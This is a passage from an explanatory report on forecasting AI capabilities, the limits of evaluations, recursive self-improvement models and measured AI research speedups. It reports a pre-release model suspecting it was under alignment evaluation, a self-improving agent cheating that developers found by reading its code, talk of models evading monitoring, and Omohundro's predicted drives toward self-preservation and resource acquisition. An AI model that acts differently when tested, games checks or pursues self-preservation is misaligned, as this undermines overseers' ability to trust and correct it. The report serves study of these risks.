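where C_m is the model's ability (not computing power, as in the earlier formulas), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Steady growth in ability produces scores that rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

A single ability score leaves out a lot about what a model can do. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took the lead on the index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

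The third remedy is to use fine-tuning to make a skill appear earlier. In 2024 Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task that the models could not yet do from a prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the skill appeared in weaker models. The researchers measured how far each amount of data shifted the point at which the skill appeared, so they could estimate when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning. In some cases they correctly predicted whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the skill.

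All three remedies start with a test of a skill that somebody has already named, so they can help when developers expect a skill but don't know when it will appear. No one would have written a test for a move like box surfing, because no one had imagined it.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods by fitting them to older models and checking the predictions against newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and converted it into a score. Using one of these two-step methods, the researchers predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with little elicitation would solve 54%.

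Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9% by then, so the first forecast was slightly high. With a minimal scaffold, the same model solved about 74%, far above the second forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their approach might be too cautious because it omitted gains from letting models reason for longer.

Human forecasters have made larger errors. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts predicted that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and forecasters with strong track records predicted 2035, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

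| What was forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 (AI experts) or 2035 (forecasters) | 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents, start of 2026 | 87% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, little elicitation, start of 2026 | 54% | About 74% |
| Length of software task, early 2026, from the earlier trend | About 5 hours | 12 hours |
| Rise in the record on Epoch's index, September to November 2026, from the earlier trend | 2 to 3 points | 5 points |

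The last row covers Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that the model scored 174, above the previous record of 169, and beat the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. Four of the five forecasts were too low, though the five cases are not a random sample.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch, shows how little warning a single benchmark can give. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no model had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) ("The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen"), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

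A score of 5% on a test of about 50 problems means two or three correct answers, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 1% to 15%. On the scale of Epoch's formula, the gap between those two rates is more than two fifths of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. A forecaster in July 2025 could not have known the starting point precisely, let alone estimated how fast scores would rise.

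At the other end, a saturated test can't distinguish a model that barely masters it from one that is far beyond it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, replaced solved problems with 68 that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other models solved none. Scores on the new test therefore start near the bottom of the scale, where forecasting is again hardest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

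Long-run trends are easier to extend, but they break without warning, and even afterwards people disagree about when and why. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch dated the start of a faster trend on its index to early 2024, when many people thought pretraining was reaching its limits. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* places the break in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and finds that it came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for this second break, but the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. If so, a forecaster who had studied OpenAI's trend could have predicted Anthropic's acceleration, but not its date.

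### Computing power as a warning sign

Governments have used training compute, the number of operations in a training run, as an early sign that a model may be dangerous. California's law on frontier AI, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training compute is useful for this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins.

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than this threshold. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the compute total includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the same thread points out that the very largest models could still have exceeded the threshold,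 since Kaplan said only "most."

A fixed threshold for training compute becomes less meaningful as methods improve. If developers get four times as much from each operation every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need a quarter of that next year and a sixteenth the year after. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs") reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. At that rate of improvement, the lower threshold would offset about 20 months of progress.

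Pachocki proposes limits based on loss and other measurements instead. These would account for better pretraining algorithms, which lower the loss. But Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's capabilities with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. This approach takes the skills themselves into account, but developers learn about them later. METR (2026) calls capability trends a lagging measure because nobody can observe them until a model has the capabilities.

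### What an evaluation can find

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do under stated conditions. Testers choose tasks, give the model tools and a budget, and score the results. For some dangerous skills, they also test people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices work through simulated steps towards a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

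Companies make promises based on tests of a model's capabilities, such as adding safeguards if the model reaches a certain level. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, argues that evaluations are not on track to fill the role these promises give them. One difficulty is that developers choose which capabilities to test in advance, which suits known dangers but may miss skills that nobody foresaw.

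Even for a listed skill, a failure in the test shows only that the testers didn't draw the skill out. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the skill, and e the chance that the test would reveal it if it does. If the test never gives a false positive, then after a negative result

$$P(\text{skill} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{\pi(1-e)}{\pi(1-e) + (1-\pi)}$$

If the prior probability π that a model has a skill is 30%, a negative result on a test that detects the skill 90% of the time lowers that probability to about 4%. If the test detects it only half the time, the probability falls to about 18%. Testers rarely know the detection rate e, and repeating the same test doesn't help much if the prompt or the tools are preventing the model from showing the skill.

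First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, measured how much a model's set-up can affect its results. In October it gave several systems the same ten problems and 24 hours, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold built on the same model, solved nine but cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the model alone. Someone who tested only the bare model would have concluded that two of those problems were beyond it.

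Users have far more time than testers and sometimes find skills that testers missed. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues showed that an existing GPT-3 model could already solve many arithmetic problems it had been getting wrong. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its accuracy on one set from 17.7% to 78.7%. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a recent case that did not come from a laboratory's own announcements. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when a polynomial map can be reversed by another, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5.

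People already knew by July that AI could solve some open problems in mathematics, so the counterexample shows the extent of a known skill more than it reveals a new one. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that researchers have not systematically compared models on the same problems, so nobody knows when models first became able to prove such results. An earlier model might have proved some of them if someone had given it the problems.

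Developers can find skills that no fixed test covers by letting staff and early users try whatever they like. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists results from pre-release testing, including three working electronic devices designed from scratch and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. However, a list of successes doesn't show how often attempts succeeded or which skills the testers failed to find.

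Testing just before release may also be too late. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's late discovery of Astra's possible hacking ability is an example.

### Models that suspect a test

A negative result is even weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. In the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic also found the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

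Alignment evaluations are more vulnerable to this problem than capability tests because they examine how a model chooses to behave. Suspicion can also distort a capability test by making the model try less hard or refuse more often, which lowers e in the formula above by an unknown amount. But a model may recognise a test and still do its best, so suspicion alone doesn't show that its performance has dropped. To judge the effect, researchers need to compare results with and without suspicion, and to know how often the same model suspects a test during real use.

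### When the system chooses its exercises

In ordinary training, developers can at least look at the list of tasks and consider what a model might learn from them. A self-directed learner creates that list during training, so its developers know the rule for choosing exercises, such as preferring those the model solves about half the time, but not which subjects the model will end up studying.

Self-directed learning also makes forecasts less reliable. Extrapolating a curve from earlier runs means assuming that later runs will use similar data, but a self-directed learner changes its data as it improves. Overall progress may still be predictable. For instance, Bailey and colleagues could estimate from the shape of a learning curve how many theorems their self-play system would eventually prove, but not which ones.

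Developers can keep a record of how a system trains or modifies itself. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's exercises are programs that anyone can store and read, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive holds every edit. Its developers discovered the agent's cheating by reading the code. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work, including the chip time, model and data involved, to verify that they have slowed their research on capabilities. Such a log could show that a training run used a certain set of exercises, but someone would still have to read the exercises to learn what they contained.

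R-Zero's question writer produces 8,000 questions a round, and a person who spent one minute reading each would need more than three working weeks. Reading a sample is quicker but can miss rare topics. If eight of the 8,000 questions concern one unusual subject, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. Another model could sort all the questions, though it might overlook a category that its instructions don't mention.

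Even a complete record of a system's training tasks would not be enough to predict its skills, because skills can transfer from one subject to another, as they did from code to mathematics in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. This also happens when people choose the tasks. If the published account of Mythos Preview's training is right, the model gained its security skills without any security exercises on its task list. Self-directed learning therefore removes a source of warning that was already unreliable.

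Records are more useful after developers discover a skill. Developers can then search them for the exercises that probably produced it. If they have also saved intermediate versions of the model, they can run the new test on each version to find out how long the skill went unnoticed.

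## The recursive self-improvement argument and its conditions

A system that chooses its own exercises is harder to forecast than one that people train. If recursive self-improvement also speeds up its progress, the system may soon reach designs that nobody has explored. Whether progress speeds up depends on a few quantities that researchers have only begun to estimate.

### From Good's machine to seed AI

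In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion needs another premise, because each machine could design a slightly better one while the gains kept shrinking. If the first redesign brings a 10% improvement and each later one brings half as much as the one before, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers avoided this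 problem by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Most of the later dispute is about whether this assumption holds.

Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. To explain what would be new about it, he distinguished weak self-improvement, in which a process improves the material it works on without becoming more intelligent itself, from strong self-improvement, in which gains in the material also make the improver more intelligent. He classed human culture and evolution as weak. The growth of culture has accelerated because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, but the improver, the human brain, has stayed roughly constant. Evolution also produced accelerating change among our ancestors without becoming a smarter process.

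Yudkowsky didn't conclude that strong self-improvement must be fast. A young seed AI would be a poor programmer, and its human programmers would do nearly all the useful work. One of its improvements might lead to a second, but the second might not lead to a third. He thought the history of culture set no minimum speed for the early stages or maximum for the later ones, because the improver never changed during that history.

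Adding hardware doesn't by itself count as recursive self-improvement. In Yampolskiy's example, a system that buys more memory runs better but is no better at improving itself. To count as recursive, it would have to design a faster kind of memory.

### The step to unforeseen skills

A simple self-improving program soon uses up the improvements it can find. In Yudkowsky's account, a program that searches more widely can keep improving for longer, but it needs exponentially more computing for each further gain. A more advanced AI would see many possible improvements at any time, but only its programmers could make it intelligent enough to see new kinds. At the last stage he described, the AI's own changes would sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds of improvement, opening up "a new volume of the design space".

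Designers can predict which skills a system will acquire by extending trends from earlier systems with similar designs. Those trends may no longer apply if a system moves to a very different design. This possibility is the best reason to expect recursive self-improvement to produce unforeseen skills.

The reasoning has two gaps. A design can be new to the system but familiar to people, like the file-editing tools that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents invented. A new design may also do only what the old one did, but more efficiently.

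Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, asked whether a system's behaviour would remain predictable after many generations of self-improvement. He argued that in some respects it would. Self-improving systems would converge on a design that follows from von Neumann's work in economics, and they would develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

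Such a system has a reason to model itself, because doing so can help it use resources efficiently. In Yampolskiy's account of Omohundro's idea, a system gains by moving resources from parts where they add little to parts where they add more. Suppose an extra hour of computing would add one point to a system's score if used for memory search and three if used for planning. To choose planning, the system needs estimates of both numbers, which are a form of self-knowledge. Omohundro later argued that goal-seeking systems would have a drive to model their own operation as well as to improve it.

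These predictions are about what a system would pursue, not what it would be able to do. Someone who correctly expects an AI to seek more computing power still doesn't know what skills it will develop along the way.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that a single system could get far ahead by improving itself. He and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008, which Yudkowsky's institute later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means a sudden takeoff.

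Hanson noted that using tools to make other tools has always contributed to economic growth, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate. He imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps a set of tools to itself and uses them to improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

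Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could support a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart's team built many of these tools, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team was years ahead of everyone else and worked on tools for making better tools, but it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

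Yudkowsky first answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", by which he meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs or changes its structure. A better publishing system saved Engelbart's engineers time but didn't change their brains, so in Yudkowsky's earlier terms it was weak self-improvement. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier successes more effectively than human teams with tools.

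The history of AI supports Hanson's view that most innovations are small. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithms have become more efficient largely through many incremental changes, and less through breakthroughs. It is less clear that these changes must come from many organisations. Engelbart had one small team, whereas a company that can run thousands of copies of an AI researcher might produce thousands of small insights by itself.

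### A model of growth

Economists have a way to make this dispute more precise. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computing needed for the same performance. Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, in the form that Ord (2026) uses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta \, L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate that the same staff can achieve falls by 24% each time A doubles.

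With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, growth slows down. But if AI does the research, L rises with A, because twice as efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If C is the available computing power, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g A^{1+e}, \qquad e = \lambda - \beta$$

where g combines the constants. The exponent e is therefore the gain from added research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. For any e other than zero, the time needed to go from A to 2A is

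$$\int_A^{2A} \frac{dA'}{g A'^{\,1+e}} = \frac{1 - 2^{-e}}{e \, g \, A^{e}}$$

Starting from 2A instead of A multiplies the doubling time by 2⁻ᵉ, so each doubling takes 2⁻ᵉ times as long as the last. When e is zero, all doublings take the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| e | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 months | 56 months |
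| 0 | 12 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 42 months | 242 months |

In all three cases, AI does all the research and software becomes about a thousand times as efficient. Even fully automated research slows down if e is negative, so Good's premise isn't enough for an explosion.

At e = 0.3, growth is hyperbolic. Under the formula, after the tenth doubling, infinitely many more occur within eight months. Ord treats such a result as a sign that the model must break down before then.

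He adds that A in this model measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in labour rather than in intelligence. A company that can run a thousand times as many copies of an AI has far more labour, but the equation doesn't show that the copies have any new skill. To infer unforeseen skills from this model, one has to assume that the extra research discovers something besides more efficient ways to run the same AI.

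### Estimates of the return to research

The sign of e depends on whether λ is larger than β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the ratio of the two from past growth. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

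They call this ratio the return to research. They assume that efficiency has roughly tripled each year and that research effort, which combines staff and computing for experiments, has also tripled, so the return is about 1. If research effort were proportional to A, e would be about zero, which is the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

At present people still do part of the research, so doubling A less than doubles the effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each gain in capability would have to add. They measure capability on Epoch's index, where multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (the number e of natural logarithms) is worth roughly 6.5 points. If each point raises research effort by a fraction u, acceleration sustains itself when

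$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times 6.5 \times u > 1$$

With a return of 1, u has to be at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the earlier model did not clearly make engineers more productive, and use a fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, and they think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

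However, an average doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining by Ho and colleagues. In 2025, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold for all stages of training, while another study by Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold. In 2026, Ho estimated tenfold for all stages. The next table shows the results of the two formulas for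 each figure, again assuming that research effort triples every year. The values of e also depend on the assumptions that AI does all the research and that λ is 0.5, a value used only for illustration.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | e | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | −0.10 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.06 | 13% |
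| 6-fold | 1.6 | 0.19 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.26 | 7% |

With a sixfold yearly gain, the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would be almost enough, and with a tenfold gain it would be more than enough. The last two rows may overstate the return, because effort has probably grown faster than threefold as companies have recently put much more AI labour into research. Still, the answer depends on which published estimate is used, so present data are not enough to determine the sign of e.

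In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the forecasters said 8%.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The model so far includes only labour as an input to research, but AI researchers also need chips to train and test models. If software efficiency rises and the number of chips doesn't, a company can run many more AI researchers but can't give each of them as many experiments.

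Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a formula such as

$$R = \left( \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2} E^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho}$$

where R is research effort, L is labour and E is computing power for experiments, all relative to today's level. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The table shows what extra researchers achieve when E stays at 1.

| How easily labour replaces experiments | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
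|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 266 |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 | 32 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the last row, AI researchers can at most double the effort, however many there are. The gain from adding researchers shrinks towards zero, and with a positive β, e eventually becomes negative even if it started out positive.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out in 2025 from changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. A company could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra staff and others extra computing, though this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

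More capable researchers might get around part of the limit by choosing better experiments. If they could forecast results reliably, as the hyperagents began to do for their own edits, they could also run fewer tests. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the returns to intelligence are too poorly understood for anyone to write down the right formula.

Training compute could become another bottleneck, because some algorithms bring large benefits only in large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability is

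$$T \times \min(A, T)$$

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T also grows. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that much past progress depended on scale in this way, though not to this extreme. If so, a burst of AI research on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the historical record implies.

Money can relieve these shortages. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and this loop already operates within AI companies. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop through software. Limited power supplies and capital, and local opposition to data centres, could also slow these economic loops.

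Data may be another limit, since some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. AI can write exercises and build training environments, as the self-play systems do, but filtering pretraining text may give only a one-time gain.

### Spurts, thresholds and delays

AI may greatly improve some parts of model training and hardly affect others, as when AlphaEvolve sped up a single routine in Gemini's training. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also begins to improve the other parts. They think spurts are likely to begin in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster. Testing a new architecture takes more.

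Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies what happens to a small extra gain as it passes through successive development cycles. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here, a is the gain that better AI could bring to research, and χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. If a laboratory's AI proposes many good improvements but the staff can check only a tenth of them, χ is low. The denominator, σ, measures how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later cycles if the reproduction number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1.

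This threshold agrees with the growth model. In the simplest case, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so the reproduction number exceeds 1 exactly when e is positive. Burtsev's version also includes the delay before a gain in one system can help produce the next.

Because of that delay, self-amplification can begin before anyone can see it. However much research a company does, an extra gain grows by at most a factor of about $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain takes almost two years to double. A company that spends heavily on people and chips can also progress very fast with a reproduction number below 1. A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence of recursion, and a slow rise doesn't rule it out.

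Burtsev also models several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 by itself, and improvements that pass from one to the other add 0.5. The combined number is

$$\rho\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = 1.1$$

where ρ now means the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The pair amplifies improvements although neither laboratory could do so alone. This makes Hanson's objection narrower. Progress that is spread across many organisations makes it harder for one of them to leave the others behind, but it doesn't prevent the whole field from accelerating.

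Ord examines how far such acceleration could go. In a simple model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the time around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero. If each cycle takes at least a month, only finitely many cycles fit into four years, and each one adds a finite amount.

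Growth could still accelerate dramatically. Rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months might look like the approach to an infinite point, but if the pattern continues, A grows roughly as

$$e^{0.05 t^2}$$

with t in months and e here the base of natural logarithms, and it is finite at every date. Ord finds it plausible that AI would first shorten the research cycle, so that growth speeds up, and that growth would then settle at a fast but steady rate when the cycle could get no shorter. It would finally level off near some ceiling.

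That ceiling could come from the training data, the type of chip, the use of neural networks or a weakness in the AI that began the process, rather than from a limit on intelligence itself. Burtsev's model reaches a similar limit because the reproduction number falls below 1 as a line of research runs out of discoveries. A new scientific idea could then start another period of growth.

### Speed and foresight

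Suppose a skill appears whenever A reaches a certain level, however long that takes. A forecaster who plots the skill against A does equally well whether A next doubles in a year or in two months. Predicting the date is much harder. In the worked example, changing e from −0.2 to 0.3 moves the tenth doubling from about 20 years away to less than five. But the forecaster could still predict which skills will come first.

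Faster growth leaves less time to notice a skill. If testers need three months to examine a system and A doubles every year, the newest system is 19% more efficient than the one they tested by the time they finish. If A doubles every two months, it is 2.8 times as efficient, and the test results apply to a system the developers have already replaced.

Faster progress can also make skills harder to foresee if it leads to bigger jumps between releases. Ord warns that such jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. If A rises tenfold over five releases, each system is about 1.6 times as efficient as the last, and a new skill may first appear in a weak form. If the same rise comes in one release, nobody outside the company sees the weak form.

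New methods threaten forecasts more than speed does. People may be able to foresee a system's skills even when A doubles every month, provided the system only finds more efficient ways to run the same kind of model. But if it invents a new way of learning, past trends may no longer predict its skills, even when progress is slow. Strong self-improvement, as Yudkowsky described it, would involve both new methods and greater speed, so people could easily blame speed for surprises that the methods cause.

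Cunningham and colleagues expect any near-term acceleration to concentrate in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Forecasters can therefore look there first. Cunningham and colleagues also describe how the acceleration might spread. A system trying only to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples and keep updating its weights while in use. It could then pick up skills in fields where nobody had trained it.

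The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that anyone has a clear framework for predicting the outcome of recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026 to list the conditions under which it would be acceptable. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they differed so much because people were imagining different results. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI. Others pictured an AI that controls factories and robots but reasons in terms people can follow, or one whose concepts are beyond human understanding.

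In that last case, slower progress would help very little. Conitzer compares the situation to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey, which the dog won't understand however much time it has. He also isn't sure anyone clearly anticipated several safety failures that leading models have shown in the past two years.

Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders would then know roughly how long they have to test one system before it helps produce the next.

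## What has been measured inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much AI speeds up their research, and Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to internal data on its progress. The figures show that research has become faster and that people still choose its goals. The speedup is hard to measure because companies can easily count lines of code but have no simple unit for research progress.

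### Code and staff estimates

Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, up from a few percent in early 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what eight times as much code would imply for research if each line were worth as much as before. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A lot depends on what a line is worth. Suppose that research output Y depends equally on code, c, and on all other work, x:

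$$Y = \sqrt{c\,x}$$

If other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times the output. But if AI uses twice as many lines for the same purpose, there is only four times as much useful code, and output doubles.

Staff estimates have other problems. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that for the figure to be literally true, AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. It judges this very unlikely.

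In its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) separated gains in speed from gains in value, because people do more of whatever AI makes easy. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic says such work wouldn't otherwise have happened, so they didn't save the company four years of labour.

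Experiments don't rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) found that in early 2025 developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR thinks AI had begun to save developers time by early 2026, but it calls its later data very weak evidence of how much time. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

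### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic repeats one test with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

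These factors depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so Claude can't make a real training run 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because the task stayed the same while the result doubled about four times in a year. But Claude doesn't have to decide what is worth optimising in this test.

The weak-supervision project of April 2026 left more open. Its agents had to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. If w is the weak model's score, c is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and s is its score after training by the weak model, the share of the gap recovered is

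$$G = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

If the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80, for instance, a score of 64.6 recovers 23% of the gap and a score of 79.4 recovers 97%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, but they worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a normal week, and used roughly $18,000 of computing.

The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found methods that work better on the models in the experiment than on models in general, a common risk when a search optimizes a single score.

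### Choosing the next step

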